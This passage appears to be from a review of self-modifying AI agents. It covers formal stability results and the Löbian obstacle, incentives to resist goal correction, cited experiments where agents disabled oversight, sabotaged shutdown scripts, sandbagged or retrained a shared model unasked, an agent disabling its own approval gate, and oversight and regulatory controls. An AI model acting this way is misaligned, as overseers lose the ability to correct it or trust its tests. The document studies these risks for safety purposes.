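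Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model. An agent that uses Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, changes how it responds to situations, but a single fixed policy still determines each action from the agent's full history.

### A guarantee for the realistic agent

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself. If its first policy π(1) is optimal, then for every history h that the agent actually goes through,

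Q₁(h, π(t)(h)) = Q₁(h, π(1)(h)),

where Q₁ measures value by the original utility function. The policy it has at time t therefore chooses actions that are as good, by the original standard, as those the first policy would have chosen.

The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose an optimal agent is considering a new policy that would choose a worse action after some observation. Because the agent gives every observation some chance of occurring, the new policy has a lower expected value than the old one, so the agent would not adopt it. The next policy it adopts is therefore also optimal, and the same reasoning applies to the one after that.

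The agent can still make useful changes, such as speeding up its code, and designers need not add a penalty for self-modification to its goal. Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy is safe in this sense, even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

The guarantee requires the agent to be perfectly rational and to know what each edit would do. It also requires that edits have no direct effect on what the agent observes or how it scores outcomes. The deterrence example violates this condition, because a rival who can read the agent's goals will react to a change in them. The guarantee also doesn't prevent an agent from tampering with its inputs. The chess agent would not change its utility function, but it might alter the chess program to report wins it had not earned.

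### Small errors that grow

No real agent is perfectly rational. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) examined how four imperfections affect the guarantee: choosing actions slightly worse than the best, having a slightly wrong utility function, having slightly wrong beliefs, and discounting the future too heavily. Only the first lets the possible loss grow over time.

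Suppose an agent's choices at the start may fall short of the best possible total by at most ε. After t steps of possible self-modification, the expected loss from that point on can be as large as

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)),

where 1/(1−γ) is the highest total that any agent could achieve. The reason is discounting. If the agent will lose an amount δ from step t onwards, this looks like a loss of only γ^(t−1)δ at the start. The agent can tolerate the loss as long as that discounted amount is no more than ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1).

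With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the highest total is 10. A loss of 5 from step 61 onwards is about 0.009 when discounted to the start, which is within the tolerance. The agent could therefore accept a successor that would later lose half of what it could achieve from then on. The table shows how the limits change.

| Agent | Step 1 | Step 21 | Step 41 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices, can modify itself | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 10 |
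| Imperfect choices, cannot modify itself | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Utility wrong by up to 0.01 per step | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Beliefs wrong by up to 0.01 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

The error of 0.01 means something different in the first two rows than in the other two, so it is more useful to compare how each limit changes over time. An agent that cannot modify itself stays within ε of the best choice in every situation, because its decision procedure never changes. A self-modifying agent has that guarantee only at the start, since its successor may use a worse procedure.

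An agent with wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong goal can begin with larger losses, but they do not grow if it optimises perfectly, because it will not adopt a successor that looks worse by its own nearly correct standard. For the same reason, an agent that discounts too heavily also has a fixed limit on its losses.

Heavier discounting makes imperfect choices more dangerous. With γ = 0.5 and the same ε, the loss could reach the maximum by the ninth step. If people really care that much less about the future, they lose at most ε by their own measure. But designers often discount only to make planning easier, and in that case the later losses matter in full.

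Tětek and colleagues describe the worst case rather than typical behavior, assuming that the agent can make any edit at any time and that nobody can correct it. They show that the loss stays within ε at any later point where the agent still chooses nearly optimally. An outside check that held each new version to the original standard could therefore stop the loss from growing, provided it measured distant consequences without discounting them. The bound is also an average over possible events, so a successor that fails only after a very rare observation may look acceptable and still lose everything when that observation occurs.

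### The Gödel machine

One response to these errors is to require a proof before every rewrite, as the Gödel machine does. This program, described by Schmidhuber in *Gödel Machines* (2003), starts with an ordinary problem-solving method and a routine that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms describing its hardware, its initial code, what is known about its environment, and the utility function it should maximise, which accounts for the computing resources used. The search routine generates candidate rewrites, each paired with a possible proof, until it proves that carrying out a rewrite now will bring higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The program then executes that rewrite, which may also replace the search routine.

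In Schmidhuber's design, "leaving the code as it is" includes continuing to search, so the program must prove that a rewrite now is better than waiting for whatever the search might find later. In this sense, each accepted rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the initial search method. The requirement is meant to keep the program from accepting the first small improvement it finds and missing a better one.

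Everitt and colleagues would call the machine realistic, because it predicts the effects of a rewrite and judges them by its present utility function. It would reject a switch to the constant goal. But Ring and Orseau note that it could still use the delusion box, since a proof that faking the inputs raises the reward would be valid.

The machine must also ignore improvements that it cannot prove useful. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would also run out of time and memory before finding some proofs. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists. This reply is less convincing for practical systems, because engineers routinely adopt changes based on tests.

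### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

A further problem arises when an agent that acts on proofs tries to create another such agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff identified it and named it the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) analysed it in an agent very similar to a Gödel machine.

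Their agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A second component, which the agent does not fully trust, can suggest a different action, but it must supply a proof in a formal theory T that this action is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action only if the proof is valid.

Now suppose the component suggests replacing the agent with a successor of the same design, which will check proofs in a theory T′. The present agent does not know which actions the successor will take, only that each will come with a proof. To approve the replacement, it needs to be able to prove

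if T′ proves φ, then φ is true,

for every statement φ of the relevant kind, such as "this action is at least as good as the default". The natural choice is for the successor to keep using the same theory, so that T′ = T. But if T could prove this rule for every statement, it could prove it for "0 = 1". Since 0 does not equal 1, T would then have proved that it contains no contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so T would be inconsistent.

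Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for some statement φ, then T already proves φ. An agent that trusted its own theory in this way could therefore prove that every action is at least as good as the default, and its safety check would approve anything.

The problem remains even if the agent confirms that its successor will never act without a proof in T, a fix suggested in the discussion of *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. This establishes only that the successor's actions will have proofs. The agent still has to get from "there is a proof that this is safe" to "this is safe", and Löb's theorem blocks that step. With a standard theory such as ZFC, the usual foundation of mathematics, the agent cannot use this argument to justify even obviously safe rewrites.

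Fallenstein and Soares show what can go wrong if an agent makes that step anyway, in a problem they call the procrastination paradox. The agent's goal is for a button to be pressed, no matter when or by whom. It can press the button now or leave everything unchanged until the next step. It reasons that its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later, so the goal will be achieved even if it waits. Every later version reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. An agent that uses ZFC cannot complete this argument, so it presses the button at once. The inability to trust a successor therefore also protects the agent from this mistake.

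A simple workaround is to give each agent a stronger theory than its successor's. The first agent uses a theory T₇ that justifies trusting T₆, its successor uses T₆, which justifies trusting T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agents reach T₀, and this argument cannot justify another rewrite.

Fallenstein and Soares also present a better partial solution, an endless sequence of theories in which each can prove that the next one's theorems are true, for a limited class of statements. Each statement in this class is that a checkable property, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world", holds at every time t. An agent can then justify any number of rewrites, as long as it can express its goal in this form.

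It is unclear how much the obstacle matters in practice. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends Löb's theorem to agents with limited memory and speed, so limited computing power does not by itself remove the problem. Fallenstein and Soares write that an approach by Christiano and colleagues, which uses probabilities instead of proofs, runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. But some researchers have since lost interest in the proof-based approach because they expect newer probabilistic methods to be good enough.

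MIRI's *New report* (2015), an announcement from the institute where Fallenstein and Soares worked, says that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but presents proofs as the best available model of a more general difficulty. An agent cannot predict everything a smarter successor will do, because then it would already be as smart as the successor. It therefore has to rely on general reasons for trusting the successor.

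Proofs may be more useful for narrower claims. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) proposes that systems able to inspect and modify themselves attach a proof to each modification, and argues that progress in verification and language models makes this idea worth revisiting. A coding agent might prove that an edit never deletes customer records, for example, without proving that the edit is beneficial overall. If a fixed checker outside the agent verifies the proofs, the agent does not have to establish that its own logic is sound, because the people who chose the checker take responsibility for that. They still have to decide which properties the agent must prove.

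### Keeping a mistaken goal

Most of this theory uses the agent's original goal as the standard for judging its behavior. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the agent's first utility function and assume that this function captures what people want. If it doesn't, the realistic agent is guaranteed to keep pursuing the wrong goal.

Suppose designers notice that they have given an agent the wrong goal and want to replace it. By its present goal, the agent expects 0.6 if they leave it alone and 0.1 if they correct it. The value of the new goal to the designers does not enter into this comparison. Suppose also that trying to block the correction costs the agent 0.05 and succeeds with probability p. Resistance is worthwhile if

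0.6p + 0.1(1 − p) − 0.05 > 0.1,

which means that p only has to exceed 10 percent. The designers could make resistance more costly or less likely to succeed, but as long as the agent has the same goal it will still look for cheaper ways to resist.

Of the three agents, the one with the best guarantee is also the one with a reason to resist correction. An ignorant agent would have no such reason, because it predicts that it will behave the same way whether or not people correct it. But because it doesn't foresee changes in its behaviour, it may also damage itself. Designers therefore can't get both stability and openness to correction just by choosing one of these three value functions.

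A goal that improves through learning creates a similar conflict. Suppose an agent starts with a rough version of what people want and is meant to refine it from experience. If it judges the future by its current version, any refinement will look like a change for the worse, so the agent has reason to stop learning. Everitt and colleagues point out that it may also stop exploring. Trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers its expected score in the short run, even though it may need to try them to discover that its beliefs about the world are wrong.

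Designers could instead give the agent a fixed goal of doing what people want, and let it learn what that is. New evidence would change its beliefs but not its goal, so a correction would be useful information. This removes the direct reason to resist correction, but the agent might still try to influence what people want or how they express it. *The Veto Variable*, a 2026 paper on human override, similarly argues from research on reward tampering that an agent can have an incentive to treat the people who specify and enforce its goals as part of the environment to shape. It also cites design conditions that remove the incentive to tamper with rewards, including having the agent evaluate plans with its current reward function. That condition resembles the realistic agent's rule, and it leaves open whether the agent would let people change the reward function themselves.

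### Do language models have goals to protect?

All these results concern agents that maximise a utility function. Critics have long doubted that actual AI systems do this. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) objects to Omohundro's description of existing AI systems as "goal seeking systems" whose goals always justify the means.

The objection has become more pressing with language models. A chess program has an explicit rule for scoring positions, but a language model has no separate component that contains its goal. What it pursues depends on its weights and on the text it has been given, and these can conflict. Saying that the model behaves *as if* it maximised something does not help. Everitt and colleagues themselves observe that, in the ordinary setting without self-modification, any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one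 that gives the highest value to whatever that policy does. Since the description fits every possible system, it gives no basis for predicting that a particular one will protect its goals.

Some experiments described earlier support the critics. GPT-5 mini gave up a standing rule because of comments in the code it was editing. In Irregular's experiment, a coding agent retrained the model that would power its future copies because an application was giving wrong answers. That looks more like Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent, which overlooks how an edit will affect its later behaviour, than an agent guarding its goals.

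Omohundro replies that the argument does not depend on a particular architecture. Designers may leave a goal implicit in a complicated algorithm. But a system that can predict the effects of its actions will realise that its future versions may also modify themselves, and it will have reason to make its present goal explicit so that those versions keep serving it. On this view, the lack of a separate goal is temporary, because a capable agent would correct it. The argument still assumes that the system starts with a stable enough goal and would not reinterpret that goal while making it explicit.

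Language models can also act to protect themselves without a separable goal. *SurvAIval* (2026), a study of self-preservation in agents that use tools, cites experiments by Meinke and colleagues in which such agents disabled oversight, copied themselves and deliberately underperformed. It also cites work by Schlatter and colleagues in which agents sabotaged a shutdown script. *SurvAIval* sorts resistance into open objections, delay, covert methods such as false reports, and direct interference with the mechanism that would remove the agent. It rates severity separately, because an agent may object but then promptly carry out its own shutdown, or agree to the shutdown but stall so long that it never happens.

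These observations weaken the claim that the theory has nothing to do with language models, but they don't establish that the models protect their goals. An agent might sabotage a shutdown script only because the shutdown would interrupt its task, or because it is imitating behaviour from its training text. An agent could also resist being switched off and still accept an edit that changed its goals.

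Researchers could test more directly which of the three value functions best describes an agent by offering it several edits to its own instructions or weights, all with the same benchmark score. Some would make it faster, some would change its goal, and some would make its goal easier to satisfy. A realistic agent would accept the faster version and refuse the new goals, a hedonistic agent would choose the easiest goal, and an ignorant agent would show no consistent preference. The researchers could then present the same change of goal as a correction from the developer and see whether the agent still refused. If it accepted, that would be encouraging but would not show that the agent will remain correctable, because, as Wang and colleagues argue, an agent's edits can also weaken the effect of later correction even if the agent has no motive to resist it.

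## Overseeing a system that changes after it was tested

A safety test shows how one version of a system behaved in the situations the testers tried. The 99.4 percent refusal rate of Shao and colleagues' coding agent, for example, no longer held once the agent had stored lessons. Wang and colleagues call such results snapshots and argue that they miss an essential property of a self-modifying agent, namely whether people can still correct its later versions.

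How far an old test result still applies depends on what changed. A new strategy within a task leaves the tested version in place, so the result fails only in contexts unlike those in the test. A new note in memory can affect any later task that retrieves it, so the developer has to repeat the test with the memory loaded. The effects of a scaffold edit are sometimes easy to confine. If an agent changes how it formats its log, and nothing else depends on the log, the old refusal results probably still hold. New weights give the developer no such reason to reuse a result, because one training run can change refusals, skills and stored private data together. A change to the approval gate does not affect how the current version behaves, so its results still hold, but they give less reason to trust later versions that the new gate approves.

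Chen and colleagues argue that developers should check safety when an agent saves a change and again when the agent reuses that change. They also point out that proving a repair takes more evidence than proving a fault. One bad run is enough to show that a saved lesson can cause harm, but showing that the harm has ended requires checking every place where the lesson, or anything the agent derived from it, could take effect again.

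### Two hundred small edits

Many small changes can undermine a test result as thoroughly as one large change. Suppose an agent makes 200 edits to itself and keeps them all, and each has a 1 percent chance of weakening a safety property, such as its habit of asking before it deletes files. If the edits are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Now suppose an approval gate catches 80 percent of harmful edits. Each edit then has a 0.2 percent chance of being harmful and getting through, so the overall chance is

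1 − 0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33.

| Share of harmful edits the gate catches | Chance that at least one of 200 edits gets through and does harm |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 10% |
| 99% | 2% |

These figures assume that harmful edits occur independently of one another, and that the gate's misses do too. Real edits come from the same model and build on one another, so this assumption will often fail. The expected number of harmful edits stays at 2 without the gate and 0.4 with it, but those edits may be concentrated in a few agents. Suppose one agent in ten has a flaw that makes 10 percent of its edits harmful, while the other nine never make a harmful edit. The average is still 1 percent per edit, but only about 10 percent of agents have any harmful edits, and without a gate those agents have about 20 each.

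If we don't know how the edits depend on each other, the chance with the gate could be anywhere from 0.2 percent to 40 percent, the sum of the 200 separate chances. This range assumes the gate keeps catching 80 percent, but an agent that sees which edits pass may start to propose edits that exploit the gate's weaknesses. The calculation also omits edits that are harmless alone but harmful together. The result is the chance that some edit does damage at some point, which may be higher than the chance that the final version is unsafe, because a later edit may repair an earlier one.

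Published catch rates are scarce, but *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for a similar job. Its system writes small programs that check whether an agent's actions are safe, and a separate auditing agent inspects each program before the system can reuse it. With a DeepSeek model, 44.78 percent of the programs for one group of tasks contained a vulnerability before the audit and 8.20 percent afterwards, a reduction of 82 percent. With GPT-4o, the share for finance tasks fell from 15.89 to 1.87 percent. A language model judged which programs were vulnerable, so the figures include its mistakes. The auditor in the DeepSeek test did about as well as the 80 percent gate, but because the starting rate was so high, a library of 200 programs would still contain about 16 vulnerable ones.

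### Whether people can still correct the agent

If some harmful edits get through, people need to be able to correct the agent afterwards. Wang and colleagues call a self-modifying agent teachable if, after any sequence of edits that its gate allows, it can still absorb new information from people, such as corrections, revised rules and new goals, and use it in later decisions. A working update procedure is not enough to meet this definition, because an agent could process every correction and still change only its answer to that exact case.

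They use the term structural incorrigibility for an agent that has lost this ability because of how it now learns, whether or not it has any motive to resist. Consider an agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η(a·g_task + b·g_correction),

where the two g terms are the directions in which each kind of feedback pushes the weights, and a and b set how strongly each one counts. Suppose the agent lowers b because corrections slow its work. After ten edits that each halve b, a correction moves the weights about a thousandth as far as it did at first. The agent continues to improve at its tasks, and its logs show that the update procedure is running normally.

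An agent could also lose the concepts that a correction relies on. Suppose it simplifies its records until "the customer agreed" and "the customer did not object" fall into the same category. A developer can then correct individual cases of consent, but the agent cannot apply the lesson generally. The approval gate may also start to reject edits that would make the agent easier to correct, because those edits lower the agent's score. Too much capacity can also keep corrections from generalizing. After a developer corrects 20 mistakes, a very flexible agent may have stored 20 exceptions and left its general behaviour unchanged.

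The best evidence that a learning system can become hard to train comes from ordinary neural networks. Wang and colleagues cite research by Dohare and colleagues and by Lyle and colleagues on the loss of plasticity described earlier. A network can lose plasticity while keeping its existing skills, so testing those skills would miss the problem. Lewandowski and colleagues attribute the decline in plasticity to changes in the curvature of the loss function, and those changes might provide an early warning.

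However, this evidence supports only part of the argument. Loss of plasticity usually affects all new learning, so developers would probably notice when the agent stopped improving at its tasks. An agent that ignores corrections but learns everything else would be harder to detect, and the research on plasticity does not show that agents develop this selective failure.

### Testing an agent's response to correction

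Wang and colleagues propose testing correctability directly. In the payments example, the developer could copy the agent and give the copy 50 corrections telling it to ask before changing currency code. They would then test the copy in 50 new situations, some involving other risky code, and measure how much its behaviour had improved. Repeating the test with the same corrections after every major edit would show whether the corrections were losing their effect.

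Another test checks whether the agent can unlearn a chosen behaviour within a fixed number of examples and a fixed computing budget. Researchers could also test whether the model still represents concepts such as deception distinctly enough for a correction to act on them. For very large models, they could run the tests on a small trainable part. Wang and colleagues suggest rejecting any edit that lowers the result below a set minimum, in addition to using the two gates described earlier. They would consider a system unsafe to deploy without further work if it passes its behavioural tests but fails a correction test.

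They also propose a plasticity reserve, which is trainable capacity that the agent's ordinary optimisation cannot use up. The reserve would probably reduce performance somewhat. They compare it to the braking distance a driver leaves, which slows the journey slightly but allows for surprises.

Their experiment gives only weak support for the theory. They trained a small model on an artificial classification task and compared a version that stopped when its step sizes added up to 2.40 with one that continued to 5.76. Accuracy on ordinary test data hardly differed, at 0.917 and 0.915. They then applied the same limited correction to both versions and measured the improvement on correction examples held back from training. The gain was 0.0050 for the first version and 0.0044 for the second, about 12 percent less.

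The spreads reported with those gains were 0.0039 and 0.0033, so the difference of 0.0006 is less than a fifth of either one. Wang and colleagues emphasise that the gains declined consistently, with a version trained only slightly past the limit gaining 0.0047, but three averages this close could easily fall in that order by chance. The correction also had very little effect on any version, so it is a poor measure of how correctable each one was.

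Even a larger difference would not show the effects of self-modification, because the model did not modify its own learning process. The researchers trained it for longer, so the result concerns ordinary overtraining. A better test would let an agent choose its own update rule under pressure to raise its task score, then compare it with an agent whose rule people had fixed. Wang and colleagues present their study as a toy illustration and do not claim that it validates the theory for real systems.

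An agent that is easy to correct can also be dangerous when the corrections are bad. The customer-service agent that began granting unreasonable refunds did so because it responded too readily to feedback. A developer therefore needs to control who can correct the agent as well as how strongly corrections affect it, and a correction test measures only the strength of the effect.

### Who guards the gate

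None of these safeguards helps if the agent can remove them. In the 200-edit example, suppose the agent disables the gate with its 50th edit. The first 50 edits go through the gate and the other 150 do not, so the chance of at least one harmful edit is

1 − 0.998⁵⁰ × 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.80.

That is close to the 87 percent for an agent that never had a gate. The edit needn't be hostile, since the agent may have made it only to save the time that checks take.

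Requiring changes to the gate to pass the gate as well works only if it tests for the right thing. An agent that drops 20 of the payments company's 200 test tasks still repairs code as well as before, so its edit passes all 200. The problem appears only later, when a worse version passes the shorter test. To catch the edit, the gate would need a separate rule about changes to itself, and the agent would have to be unable to change that rule.

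Lin and colleagues argue that when safety checks are part of the system an agent edits, they become something for the agent to optimise. Wang and colleagues accept that this applies to their own proposals, and say that a gate is meaningful only if it cannot be changed, is enforced by something outside the agent, or holds changes to itself to the same standard as other edits.

Developers have several ways to control self-modification, and these work at different times.

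| Control | What it can prevent | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by a person or outside system | A harmful edit taking effect | Harm that the reviewer does not recognise | Reviewing time and slower improvement |
| Code the agent cannot edit | Changes to the gate, the tests or the means of stopping the agent | Harmful edits elsewhere | People must make any improvements to that code |
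| Logs | Nothing by themselves, but they help people find a cause | Records that the agent can alter or avoid creating | Storage and time to read them |
| Saved versions | Permanent loss of a tested system | Harm before anyone notices a problem | Storage, especially for weights |
| Rollback | Further harm from a bad version | Earlier actions and copies in other systems | Loss of useful changes made since |

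Human approval can fail on edits that look harmless, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers showed. It is also slow: reviewing 200 edits at 15 minutes each takes 50 hours. Reviewers could save time by letting the agent change ordinary notes freely and examining only edits to permissions, tests or weights, but then someone has to check that the notes do not in effect grant permissions.

Logs and saved versions are most useful together. If a safety property fails somewhere in a series of 200 edits and stays broken, a developer can test the middle version, discard the half that cannot contain the cause, and repeat. Eight tests are enough to find the edit. This search would be impossible if the agent had overwritten its old versions. Saving text and code takes little storage, but a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 200 copies would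 need 28 terabytes.

After a rollback, an old test result applies again only if all the relevant parts of the system were rolled back together. If the developer restores last month's code but keeps this month's memory, the system is running a combination that nobody has tested. Restoring a saved copy of the weights also brings back any faults that later training had fixed.

### Approving the change and the resulting model

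Irregular recommends separate controls on whether an agent may modify a model and on how people evaluate and approve the resulting model. Its experiment, in which an agent retrained a shared model to repair an application, shows why a single approval is not enough.

Suppose the agent had asked first and a manager had let it train the model on examples of correct queries. This would have settled whether training was within the agent's task, but the manager could not have known that the new model would stop refusing a request that the old one refused. Now suppose nobody had authorised the training, but the new model passed every test. The agent's decision would still be unacceptable, because other teams relied on the same model and had not agreed to a replacement.

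A company could implement this by giving the agent access to training tools but not to deployment. The agent would produce a candidate model, and a separate team or program would test it for every service that uses it. For the shared model, the tests would cover refusals and the recall of private data as well as the accuracy of the queries. The drawback is that a quick repair would need two decisions, possibly by different people. One approval based on the finished code may be enough for a scaffold edit that affects only one small tool, because the reviewer can read the code and restore the old version.

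### Rules for systems that keep learning

Regulators have faced a milder version of this problem with products that learn after sale. The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, to check it against the law's requirements in a conformity assessment. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 96 Guidelines from the Commission on the implementation of this Regulation* covers changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affect the system's compliance or intended purpose.

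The law makes an exception for systems that keep learning. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, from the Act's preamble, adds that the assessment must have covered these changes. It also uses broader wording for when a new assessment is needed, namely after a change that "may affect" compliance. Almost any edit to an agent's planning code might meet that description, so whether an edit requires a new assessment could depend on which wording regulators follow.

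These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The regulation also removed machinery from the full high-risk regime and left the rules for AI in machinery to further legislation. None of the amendments White & Case lists changes the test for substantial modification.

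*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation research centre CERRE, shows how hard the test can be to apply. An employer that retrains its ranking system on the latest applications may change how accurate it is for different demographic groups. Another employer might only lower the score needed for the shortlist, which changes the risk without any new code or training data. The first assessment is the reference point in such cases. Providers therefore have a strategic choice about how many changes to describe at the start, since describing more may reduce the number of new assessments they need later.

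Even a planned change to one system can cause problems in others that rely on it. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and passes its score to others that advise on anaesthetics and monitor for complications. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, which makes it more accurate. But the same score now means something different, and the other systems may be working outside the range in which their providers validated them. An agent that improves its own memory or tools could cause the same problem for other agents that rely on its output.

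The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles planned changes to medical devices through predetermined change control plans, which Congress authorised in 2022. A manufacturer submits the device for review with a plan that describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time, as long as it follows the agreed method. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application.

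For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain heart-monitoring software every six months on recordings from new hospitals. The plan could require every new version to detect at least 95 percent of dangerous rhythms in a fixed test set. Nobody knows the new weights in advance, but the FDA can judge the data, the training method and the test.

### Specifying changes that the system chooses

The heart monitor's plan works because people choose what kind of change to make and the software only learns the details. An agent that writes its own edits also chooses the kind of change, and it does so after the regulator has approved the plan, so no plan can list those edits individually.

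A plan could limit the changes an agent makes to itself by specifying which files the agent can edit, how far it can move each setting and which tests every version must pass. Under the Two-Gate rule, people similarly fix the largest permitted model family before the agent chooses among its members.

Even when there are limits on how an agent can modify itself, it can be hard to assess every version they allow. If an agent can adjust only a warning threshold between 0.4 and 0.6, testers can try both ends and several values in between. If it can switch 30 parts of its scaffold on or off, there are 2³⁰ combinations, or more than a billion, and testers can sample only a few. If it can write its own standing instructions, the limits rule out very little.

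The plan could rely on an outside check to test each edit as it arrives. That would be a reasonable safeguard, but the approval would then cover the procedure for judging changes rather than the changes themselves. It is unclear whether this would satisfy a law that requires the provider to determine the changes in advance. A provider could argue that it had determined the permitted range, while a regulator could answer that nobody had assessed what the agent might do within it. The provider's argument is stronger for narrow settings than for code or weights that the agent can change freely.

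Another reason the European rules fit agents poorly, according to CERRE, is that general-purpose systems usually have no first assessment to serve as a reference point. A company may give such an agent access to all its internal systems, and the agent may then start doing high-risk work, such as comparing job candidates, without anyone assigning it that purpose. CERRE finds the present rule badly suited to a purpose that emerges from a system's own behaviour. The payments agent would probably not count as high-risk, so its safety would depend on the company's own controls.

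### Developers' rules and missing thresholds

The leading AI companies' published policies on the risks of AI that improves AI mostly concern how capable a model is at research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes self-improvement among the capabilities it tracks, and its highest level involves fully automated AI research. Google DeepMind's policy from the same year describes the risk as misuse of models that can speed up AI progress. Irregular's agent removed a safeguard from every service that used a shared model, but it would probably fall far below such thresholds because it only retrained that one model to answer queries.

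The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 applies more directly to such a case. It tells the model not to influence the training or values of AI models, including itself, in ways that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. The last condition matters because nobody had told Irregular's agent not to train the model. But the rule works only if the agent realises that its repair will change a model that others depend on, and correctly guesses whether people would prohibit the change. The rule also relies on the system that needs oversight to follow it, so it cannot replace a control outside that system.

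Anthropic has also introduced measures that make Claude less effective at frontier model development, such as building systems for large-scale training, according to its documentation for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company says it did so because recent models can accelerate their own development. Willison also highlights Jonathon Ready's complaint that users would not know when Claude had stopped helping them. These measures may slow the development of competing models, but they do not determine what an agent may change in its own memory or scaffold.

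A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals for focusing on capability and catastrophic risk without dividing up the self-improvement loop. It proposes five levels of control. Ordinary research assistance would need no extra limits, while automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal would require isolation and logs. A system that proposes its own hypotheses and changes its own structure would also need limits on its resources and outside tests. Systems that do most of the research would need a licence and continuous audits, and unsupervised development of fully self-improving systems would in principle be banned.

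The scheme also separates proposing, making and evaluating changes, so that no single system controls the whole loop, and it requires human approval for every major change. This addresses the problem of the editable gate more directly than a capability threshold does, but "major" needs a definition. A rule based on the size of an edit would let through the payments agent's removal of 20 tests, which was only a few lines long.

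There is still no agreement on when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring or a pause, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI)* (2026). The institute, a US non-profit, began the project in August with the Future of Life Institute and an initial grant of $875,000. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* lists the project's aims, including identifying risk thresholds and planning what should happen when a system crosses one. It defines recursive self-improvement as a compounding loop in which a system makes itself meaningfully more capable and uses the improved version to make further improvements.

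That definition would exclude many of the changes that make old safety tests unreliable. An agent that saves a bad lesson or deletes a check may not get better at improving itself. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first article in the institute's series, discusses how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Focusing on configurations is useful because developers can check some of them without measuring intelligence or predicting an acceleration. For example, they can already find out whether an agent has permission to edit its own gate and how many edits it has kept since anyone outside the loop last tested it.
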